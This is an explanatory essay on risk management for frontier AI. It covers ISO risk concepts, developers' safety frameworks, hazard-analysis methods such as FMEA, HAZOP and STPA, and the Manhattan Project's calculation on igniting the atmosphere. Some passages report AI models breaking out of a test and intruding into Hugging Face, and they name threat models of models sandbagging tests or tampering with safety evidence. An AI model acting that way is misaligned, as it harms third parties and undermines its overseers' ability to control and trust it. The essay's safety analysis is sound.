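# Risk management and threat assessment in high-stakes AI development

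## What risk management is and how AI developers came to adopt it

Risk management is the work of finding out how an organisation's activities could cause harm, judging how likely and severe that harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level the organisation has decided to accept. Programmes in which one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, crewed spaceflight and submarines, have developed formal methods for it. Since 2023 the frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been writing documents with the same purpose, called safety frameworks, which set out how they identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Whether these companies assess threats as the older programmes do is largely a question of fact, but it is harder to decide whether they should, because a language model is not much like a reactor.

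### The basic terms

A family that keeps strong painkillers in an unlocked bathroom cabinet has created a *hazard*, a state of a system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. The unlocked cabinet may cause no harm for years, until a small child is alone in the room with a stool to climb on. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what result. For example, a visiting three-year-old could climb up, open the bottle, swallow six tablets and stop breathing before anyone notices. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so it is low in a house that children never enter, even though the pills are just as poisonous there. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a lock on the cabinet. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, here because somebody will eventually forget to turn the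 key. *Risk tolerance* is the greatest risk the family will accept, stated in advance. A good lock may be enough if the parents accept a one-in-a-million chance of a poisoning each year, but they would have to remove the pills from the house if they accept no chance at all.

These meanings are close to those in ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines a hazard more broadly, as a "potential source of harm", which would make the pills themselves the hazard. It also divides the probability of harm into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For the painkillers, these are how often small children visit, how easily one could open the bottle, and how near an adult is. The family can change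 each of these separately.

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Calling a product safe is therefore a claim about both how much risk remains and how much is acceptable, and the guide's wording ties the latter to society rather than the manufacturer. ISO/IEC consider it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as "free of risk", and they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

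The child's poisoning is an accident. Suppose instead that a guest searches the cabinet for opioids to sell. The hazard is the same, but a child-resistant cap won't stop an adult, and a guest who finds a lock will look for the key. Records of past accidents are a fairly good guide to future ones, as long as conditions stay similar. They are less reliable for predicting the actions of people who search for the weakest safeguard and change their method when someone strengthens it. Guide 51 only partly addresses this problem. It asks designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but its examples are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, whose behaviour is predictable and not malicious.

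Threat assessment for AI has to cover accidents and deliberate misuse together. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market, but some events do not fit a single category. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI caused the intrusion by accident, but Hugging Face needed the same defences against it as against a deliberate attack.

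### The risk management cycle

The usual sequence of steps in risk management comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines for organisations of any kind. ISO says that organisations cannot be certified for following them. ISO 31000 defines risk differently from Guide 51, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive. Under that definition, a company could manage risk conscientiously with its share price as the objective. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, since the aim is to protect people.

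The cycle begins with *scope*. The organisation defines the system and its boundaries, who will use it and for what, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. This limits where the team needs to look for hazards. The organisation also sets the criteria for later deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Setting them this early matters because a team that has already seen its risk estimate can choose a threshold just above it.

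*Identification* lists the sources of risk within the boundary, the events that could follow, the safeguards already in place and the consequences. The later steps depend on this list being reasonably complete, because no one estimates the probability of an event that was left off it. *Analysis* then assigns each entry a severity and a likelihood, in words or in numbers (ISO permits both). *Evaluation* compares these estimates with the criteria set at the beginning to decide whether to accept the risk or reduce it.

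If the decision is to reduce the risk, the next step is *treatment*, for which ISO/IEC prescribe an order of preference. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. The family would ask the doctor for a less dangerous drug before buying a lock, and would buy the lock before leaving a note for the babysitter. Removing the hazard comes first because guards break and people ignore instructions. Treatment can also create new risks, such as a key hidden so well that the patient cannot reach the medicine at night, so designers have to check for those too. They then evaluate the residual risk and repeat the process until it is tolerable.

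*Monitoring* continues for as long as the system is in use. ISO observes that controls do not always have the effect people assumed, which an organisation can discover only by checking. Monitoring also covers incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). The organisation uses what it learns to update the scope and the list of hazards. ISO/IEC would also have it review the level of risk it tolerates when better technology makes a lower risk affordable.

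Each step in risk management relies on the results of the one before it, so a mistake in one step can cause mistakes in later ones. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The mistake at the analysis stage led to a missing safeguard later.

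### Who the developers are and what they plan for

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of them was Chinese. Most of the twelve are concerned with catastrophes, but Cohere's framework deals with threats such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

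METR found that the three most common threat models were a model helping someone make a biological weapon, a model automating cyberattacks (for instance on critical infrastructure), and automated AI research, in which models do the work of the people who build models. Fewer frameworks, among them those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, included loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and evade correction.

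Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how specific these threat models can be. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree who want to produce a known type of weapon. The other concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new type, which could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. On loss of control, Anthropic's near-term worry is that AI systems working inside AI companies might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether a model is safe. Automated research is an indirect threat, because it could speed up progress so much that all the other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

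In cybersecurity, a dangerous capability that AI developers had planned for has already appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

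The companies sell similar products but do not all plan for the same risks. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put a model's ability to replicate itself, undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform on tests into "Research Categories", which, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, while Google keeps "harmful manipulation" in its own. These are disagreements at the identification step of the cycle, and a risk left out at that step gets no estimate later under the framework.

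### From voluntary policies to law

METR proposed the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the original policy set out a series of increasing capability levels, specified the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, whose central thesis was that safety requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when to proceed. Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

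Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish documents of this kind, and four more joined afterwards. METR counted twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025, compared with the twenty companies that had agreed to publish one.

The frameworks resemble one another because the later ones grew out of the earlier ones. METR lists nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven describe how they will prevent theft of model weights (the files that hold a trained model). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine name conditions for halting deployment, and eight name conditions for halting development. Nine commit to a schedule of tests, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full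 abilities during them. Tests that don't do this can underestimate the model. The nine elements don't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, although probability is one of the two parts of Guide 51's definition of risk.

Some frameworks now follow the standard cycle fairly closely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers risk identification, "inherent" risk (the risk before any mitigation), mitigation, residual risk and a decision on acceptance. An engineer from another industry would recognise these steps, but would find their content less familiar. A model that reaches none of the capability thresholds counts as acceptable without further calculation, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic has moved towards estimating risk directly. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic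 (2026) describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models.

That same version changed what Anthropic promises. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. A nuclear operator can seldom make this argument, because its regulator also binds its domestic competitors. Anthropic thinks the best solution would probably be third parties with authority over all the relevant developers.

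OpenAI is also changing its framework, most of which dates from 2023. In August 2026 the company said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. That break-in happened when there was no product to withhold, and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by stage, beginning with research and internal use.

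Legislators have begun to build on these documents. GovAI counts them among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses for catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds and must then comply with them by law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may have more than one such document. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in its own policy and deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

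Developers have adopted the vocabulary of risk management and much of its sequence of steps, and the law in some places now requires them to document the process. But Ziosi and colleagues find that safety practice at the frontier is often out of line with the established standards, and may even undermine them. Part of the difficulty is that Guide 51 starts from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. Ziosi and colleagues also sort the open problems by cause, which matters for deciding whether AI developers should work as other dangerous programmes do. Copying a reactor operator's procedures will not give developers a way to measure a danger if scientists have not agreed on one. Other problems arise because a developer has not applied an accepted method, and the novelty of the technology explains very little of these.

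## Finding hazards before they cause harm

Other dangerous industries have long-established methods for identifying hazards, the step in the risk management cycle where a team lists what could go wrong. AI developers could try these methods without waiting for new science, although some fit AI better than others.

### Why brainstorming is not enough

The simplest way to find hazards is to bring experienced people together and ask what worries them. This is quick and often identifies the most serious dangers. But people think most readily of accidents like those they have seen, and two specialists may each assume that the other is covering the area where their fields overlap. When the suggestions stop, the team also can't tell whether it has found all the hazards.

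A *hazard analysis* is a systematic procedure for finding the ways a system can cause harm before it does. A team goes through the system in a fixed order and asks the same questions about every part, including those that seem harmless. The team records its work so that later readers can see what it examined and what it skipped. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that a company without such a method cannot be highly confident that it has found every significant risk.

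The Structured What-If Technique, one of the established methods that Ziosi and colleagues describe, is guided brainstorming. A group of experts works through prompts such as "timing" and "amount", asks "what if?" about each, and has to supply the answers itself. Other methods give the experts more help.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) summarises the procedure. A team lists the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and works out how each could go wrong. It then records the cause and impact of each of these *failure modes*.

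Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, and *occurrence* is how often the failure is likely to happen. *Detection* is how hard it is to notice in time, so a 10 means staff would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failure that has the highest number.

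Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a filter, a small program that blocks dangerous requests. Part of its table might look like this, with scores chosen for illustration:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Lets a dangerous request through | The user writes in a language that the filter handles badly | Someone gets help with a weapon | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
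| Filter | Blocks a harmless request | The request contains an alarming word | A chemistry student gets no answer | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |
| Conversation log | Stops recording | The disk is full | Staff cannot investigate an attack | 6 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

Helping with a weapon scores 9 × 3 × 7 = 189. Leaving the student's question unanswered scores 3 × 9 × 7, also 189, so a manager who read only the last column would think the two problems equally urgent. Such ties are common because the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

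The underlying problem is that multiplication treats the scores as quantities when they are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. A catastrophe can therefore rank below a nuisance. For example, a failure scored 10 × 2 × 5 gets 100, while one scored 4 × 6 × 5 gets 120. Small disagreements between engineers can also determine whether a failure gets fixed. If one engineer rates the weapon failure 8 for detection instead of 7, its number rises from 189 to 216, which is enough to get the filter fixed in a company that acts only on numbers above 200. A team can avoid the worst of these problems by dealing with every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

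According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models help people write a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) faster and suggest failures they may not have listed. But the models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so a person has to check the results.

The table is more useful than the number because it makes a team write down a cause, technical or not, for every failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The causes it lists include unclear rules about whom to alert, weak control over changes, and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

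### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes one section of a plant at a time and states what the designers intended to happen there. The team then combines each relevant quantity, such as flow or temperature, with *guide words* such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination is a possible deviation, and the team looks for its causes and consequences.

Suppose a pipe should carry 50 litres of cooling water a minute to a tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat. "No flow" could mean that the pump has lost power, in which case the tank overheats and may burst. "Less flow" could mean a partly clogged filter, and the temperature would rise more slowly. "More flow" could make the tank too cold, which slows the reaction and lets unreacted chemicals build up. When the tank warms again, they can all react at once. A brainstorming group might never raise this case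 because extra cooling seems safe, but a team using the guide word "more" would consider it.

An AI company can also apply the guide words to its own procedures. Suppose staff are meant to read each conversation within an hour of an automatic monitor flagging it. "No review" could happen if the alerts go to someone who has left the company. "Less review" could happen in a busy launch week, when staff read only a sample. "More review" could mean so many alerts that tired reviewers approve the conversations without reading them.

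The method works less well on the model itself. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered HAZOP and FMEA for a study of how AI companies use their own models, but chose neither. In their view, HAZOP needs well-defined sections with a clear intent and does not account for an adversary, while FMEA lists the failures of single components and is less suited to dangers from interactions between components.

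### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down as soon as sensors on the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs was also known to produce false signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software took the false signal for a landing and shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. A team that asked only how each part might fail could easily have missed this.

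Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anyone or anything that makes decisions to keep a process within limits, such as a pilot, a computer program or a committee. Analysts look for decisions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and then for reasons why a controller might make them. They can therefore analyse managers and software together. Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures behind it, do not easily represent a sensible decision based on wrong information.

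The method has four stages. An imaginary AI company's decision to release a model shows how they work.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first agrees which losses it wants to prevent, in this case death or injury to people outside the company. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can contain. "A terrorist wants a weapon" is not a hazard in this sense, because the company cannot control it. "The filter crashes" is a possible cause of the hazard, and the team looks for causes later. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means. The team can then restate each hazard as a constraint. For this one, the safeguards must be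 able to contain the model's dangerous abilities for as long as the public can use it.

**The control structure.** Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. In this company, the chief executive sets launch dates and appoints a release committee. The committee approves a release or withdraws its approval, and engineers then make the model available or switch it off. Information comes back as test results, monitoring reports and user complaints. The committee acts on its beliefs about how capable the model is and how well the safeguards work. In STPA, these beliefs are called the committee's *process model*. The team can sometimes spot a problem from the diagram alone, such as a manager who controls something but receives no information about it.

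**Unsafe control actions.** The team then applies four tests to every decision in the drawing. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the circumstances. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes are necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas apply the test for duration only to actions that continue over time. The example treats approval as continuous because, although signing it takes a moment, the permission stays in force until the committee withdraws it.

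| Test of "the committee approves release" | When this would be dangerous |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A new version closes a known gap in the safeguards. The committee does not approve it, and the public goes on using the old one. |
| Given when unsafe | The model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and users can easily get past its filter. |
| Given too early or too late | The committee approves before the testers have finished, or approves a repaired version two weeks after a way round the old safeguards has become public. |
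| Ended too soon or kept too long | The committee withdraws a repaired version over a minor fault, which returns users to the unrepaired one. Or approval stays in force after users have found a reliable way round the safeguards. |

Most people would think of "given when unsafe" without help, but it is less obvious that refusing a release can be dangerous, or that a good approval can become a bad one months later without the committee doing anything. At this stage the team ignores any safeguards that would catch the mistake, because in the worst case they would fail. Leveson and Thomas maintain that the tests cover every way an action can be unsafe. Even if they are right, a team still has to think of the circumstances that would make an action unsafe, and it can overlook some.

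**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why a reasonable committee would do any of these things. It also looks for ways that good decisions are not carried out, such as when the committee withdraws approval for a model but nobody tells a partner company that also offers it.

One scenario explains how the committee could approve a dangerous model in good faith. Testers examine the model in March, when it can only answer questions. Over the next six weeks, engineers train it further and connect it to a web browser and a tool for running code. In May the committee reads the March report, which is accurate about the March model, and approves the release. Everyone has done their job, but the committee's beliefs are out of date. The safety requirement is therefore that *testers must examine the exact version and tools that the public will get, and any later change must suspend the approval until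 they have repeated the relevant tests*. Developers can be wrong about their own models, as OpenAI was when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. For an AI company, the possible adversaries include a model that deliberately did badly on its tests.

The organisational scenario begins with the same decision. A competitor has announced a launch, and the chief executive has promised customers a date. The head of testing asks for two more weeks. The committee's members cannot move the date, and they report to the head of product, whose bonus depends on it. They approve the release on condition that the tests continue afterwards. By the time a test reveals a serious danger, thousands of customers rely on the model and withdrawing it is much harder. Better tests would not have helped,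 because the committee already knew that testing was unfinished. The requirement is that *someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch must be able to refuse or withdraw approval, and only a person senior to the head of product may overrule them, in writing*. The handbook has similar sample requirements for engineering companies, including that technical decisions should be independent of business considerations when the schedule conflicts with quality, and that a higher authority than the project manager should settle disputes.

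Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, including FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so these claims need independent support. Carlucci and colleagues, who used STPA, expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. The method does record those judgements so that others can check them. STPA also cannot measure a model's abilities. It can show that the committee needs to know whether the model could help with a weapon, but the committee can only find out by testing the model.

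### How AI developers look for hazards

AI developers mostly use less structured methods to find hazards. One is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in September 2025 and found references to "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting", but no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may do more than they publish, so he recommends that they name their method in their frameworks, where outsiders could judge it.

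Red-teaming is valuable because it tests a real system against people trying to defeat it. But red-teamers attack what they can reach, which is usually the model and its filters. They could spend months on the imaginary company's model without discovering that its release committee cannot move a launch date. Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for overseeing an AI agent and identified technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the outline had not made explicit, though he does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

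Two other reviews found that developers examine only part of the problem. Ziosi and colleagues write that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to it and which tools it connects to. The added tools that made the March test report misleading are an example of what gets less attention. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the published risk scenarios helpful but not yet comprehensive. Each tends to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and few follow the whole chain of events from hazard to harm.

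The study by Carlucci and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to apply these methods to the companies themselves. They combined public documents from several frontier developers, together with the relevant law, into a description of one generic company. They then checked it with a relative of STPA that engineers use on early design documents. This produced about 50 gaps and questions. The documents had a good deal to say about access controls, monitoring and code review, but much less about who sets policy. For four important tasks, Carlucci and colleagues could find no named person or body responsible:

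- maintaining the rules on access
- assessing catastrophic risk
- pausing or restricting a system
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues also found a named role with the authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with the authority to narrow it. In the release example, this corresponds to approval "kept too long", since somebody has to be able to end it. They stress that they analysed published structures and that a company may well have such a person without saying so. Still, California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but an outsider cannot check who does it.

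Other researchers are adapting these methods to AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the stages of STPA for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its behaviour by trial and error rather than following a design written by engineers. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that applies FMEA to the steps engineers follow to build machine-learning models.

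### Is it too slow for a fast programme?

A frontier developer may release several models a year, so an analysis that took a year would describe a system that had already been replaced. The people doing it would also have less time for testing and security. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes methods like STPA as rigorous but identifies the labour they require as the main obstacle to wider use.

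The usual reply is that Google has tried STPA. Mylius cites a 2021 report on a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of Google's services. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which is little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Mylius adds that much of an analysis can be reused for the next model, and that a team in a hurry can start with the worst losses.

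Google has since expanded this work. Tim Falzone, a co-author of the pilot report, and Ben Treynor Sloss described it in a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. They say each analysis takes some "engineer-weeks" and report that Google found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused an outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss's main example is a 2021 failure at Google. A program there reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service was not using all of it. The program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a cut that would leave the service without enough resources. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no warning, and the cut caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed, but the information it received was wrong and the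 warning that should have followed was missing. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers often understand such feedback less well than the commands themselves. The delay also shows why it helps to look for hazards as well as failures, since Google could have prevented the outage during those weeks if anyone had known about the danger.

This is reasonable evidence that STPA can be affordable in a large, fast-moving software company, but weaker evidence that it would prevent an AI catastrophe. Google's engineers were looking for outages, which happen often enough for a company to learn what causes them and usually end when someone restores the service. Nobody can check a list of ways to lose control of an AI system against a record of past catastrophes. The estimate of four incidents was a judgement made with hindsight, and no second team used another method for comparison. The pilot report's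 other author, John Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) says that his team at Google has prevented major incidents by using STPA during design, but the summary of his talk contains no figures. According to Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, engineers adapted the pure method to make it more practical for commercial software, so the full procedure might cost more.

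Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, describe a smaller analysis at Google that is closer to the organisational half of the release example. It covered an internal programme that selected training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. They found that the programme needed stronger support from its leaders and better information about whether the training worked. Ram and Holthaus call the analysis accurate but "not exhaustive". No lives depended on the training materials, and a developer would need far more than 50 hours for a decision that could put many people at risk.

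Language models could further reduce the effort STPA takes. Mylius points out that STPA divides the work into small, well-defined tasks, which a model can do more reliably than an open-ended search for dangers. A tool that uses a model this way would also need to be analysed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats such a tool as a safety-relevant system and applies STPA to it, with the engineer on call included in the analysis. AI developers have a particular reason to do the same, because AI systems might tamper with safety evidence, a risk that worries Anthropic.

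A developer could settle much of the argument about cost with a trial. Mylius suggests having one or two people carry out an STPA for a single threat model and comparing the results with the hazards the developer had already identified. The developer would record the hours spent and the number and severity of any new scenarios. Google is well placed to do this because its reliability engineers already use STPA, although Mylius found no systematic method of hazard identification in Google DeepMind's safety framework.

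## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation: the atomic bomb and the atmosphere

Once a hazard is on the list, someone has to judge whether it could happen. During the Second World War, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to judge whether a bomb could set fire to the air and kill everything on Earth. They had no past accidents to count, and a full-scale test would itself have run the risk, so they had to rely on a calculation.

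### How the question arose

An atomic bomb works by fission, in which heavy nuclei such as those of uranium split and release energy. Light nuclei can release energy through fusion, when two collide hard enough to merge or rearrange into other nuclei. Because nuclei repel one another, fusion requires enormous heat. In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley. They included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They were considering a bomb in which the heat of fission would start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

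J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to cross the country by train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, cite Compton's memoir as saying that the two men decided they needed further experiments to be sure. They date the trip to the summer of 1942, and Bethe also remembered it as 1942, but the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later.

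Bethe did a first calculation while Oppenheimer was away. He told Horgan in a 1991 interview, included in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension.

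These are memories from almost half a century later. The surviving technical account, a Los Alamos report known as LA-602 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. The wartime calculations probably followed similar lines, but we cannot tell from LA-602 exactly what anyone knew on the morning of Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. Teller conceded something similar in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that the conclusions before the first test had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending the safety of the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had reason to exaggerate the contrast.

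### Why the air does not burn

A log keeps burning only if the fire produces heat at least as fast as the heat escapes. LA-602 applies the same test to air. If a bomb heats a patch of air until its nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse, the fragments fly off at high speed and heat the nuclei around them, which makes more fusion likely. But the fragments also heat electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The surrounding air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the patch. If energy leaves faster than fusion replaces it, the patch cools and the reaction stops.

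The report's *safety factor* is the rate at which the patch loses energy divided by the rate at which it produces energy. Any value above 1 means the burning cannot spread. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they came close enough to touch, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of the most favourable case. They also assumed that the fragments would deposit this energy on the spot instead of carrying it away.

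Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could heat the air that much. But Bethe (1946), in a public article that March, estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach only about a million degrees, a hundred thousand times less. Much of the heat goes into the casing and other inert parts of the bomb. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter than Bethe's estimate, and the reaction between hydrogen and carbon there still takes millions of years to use up the carbon. LA-602 also describes a second process that would cool a large fireball. In Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton, X-rays on their way out would collide with hot electrons and take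 still more energy from them.

The report nevertheless ends with doubts. It cannot rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and it warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It calls further work highly desirable because of the complexity of its argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

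Physicists supplied those foundations in the early 1950s by measuring nitrogen fusion with an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the scientists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb that released 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

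Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction that LA-602 omitted. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its share in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have ignited the air, but its omission shows that exaggerating every reaction on a list doesn't protect against one that was left out.

### The three-in-a-million limit

In many accounts, Compton set a limit on the risk before the test. The source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If this is true,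 Compton had a risk tolerance like those regulators later set for reactors and aircraft.

The number has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in a hundred thousand, ninety times higher.

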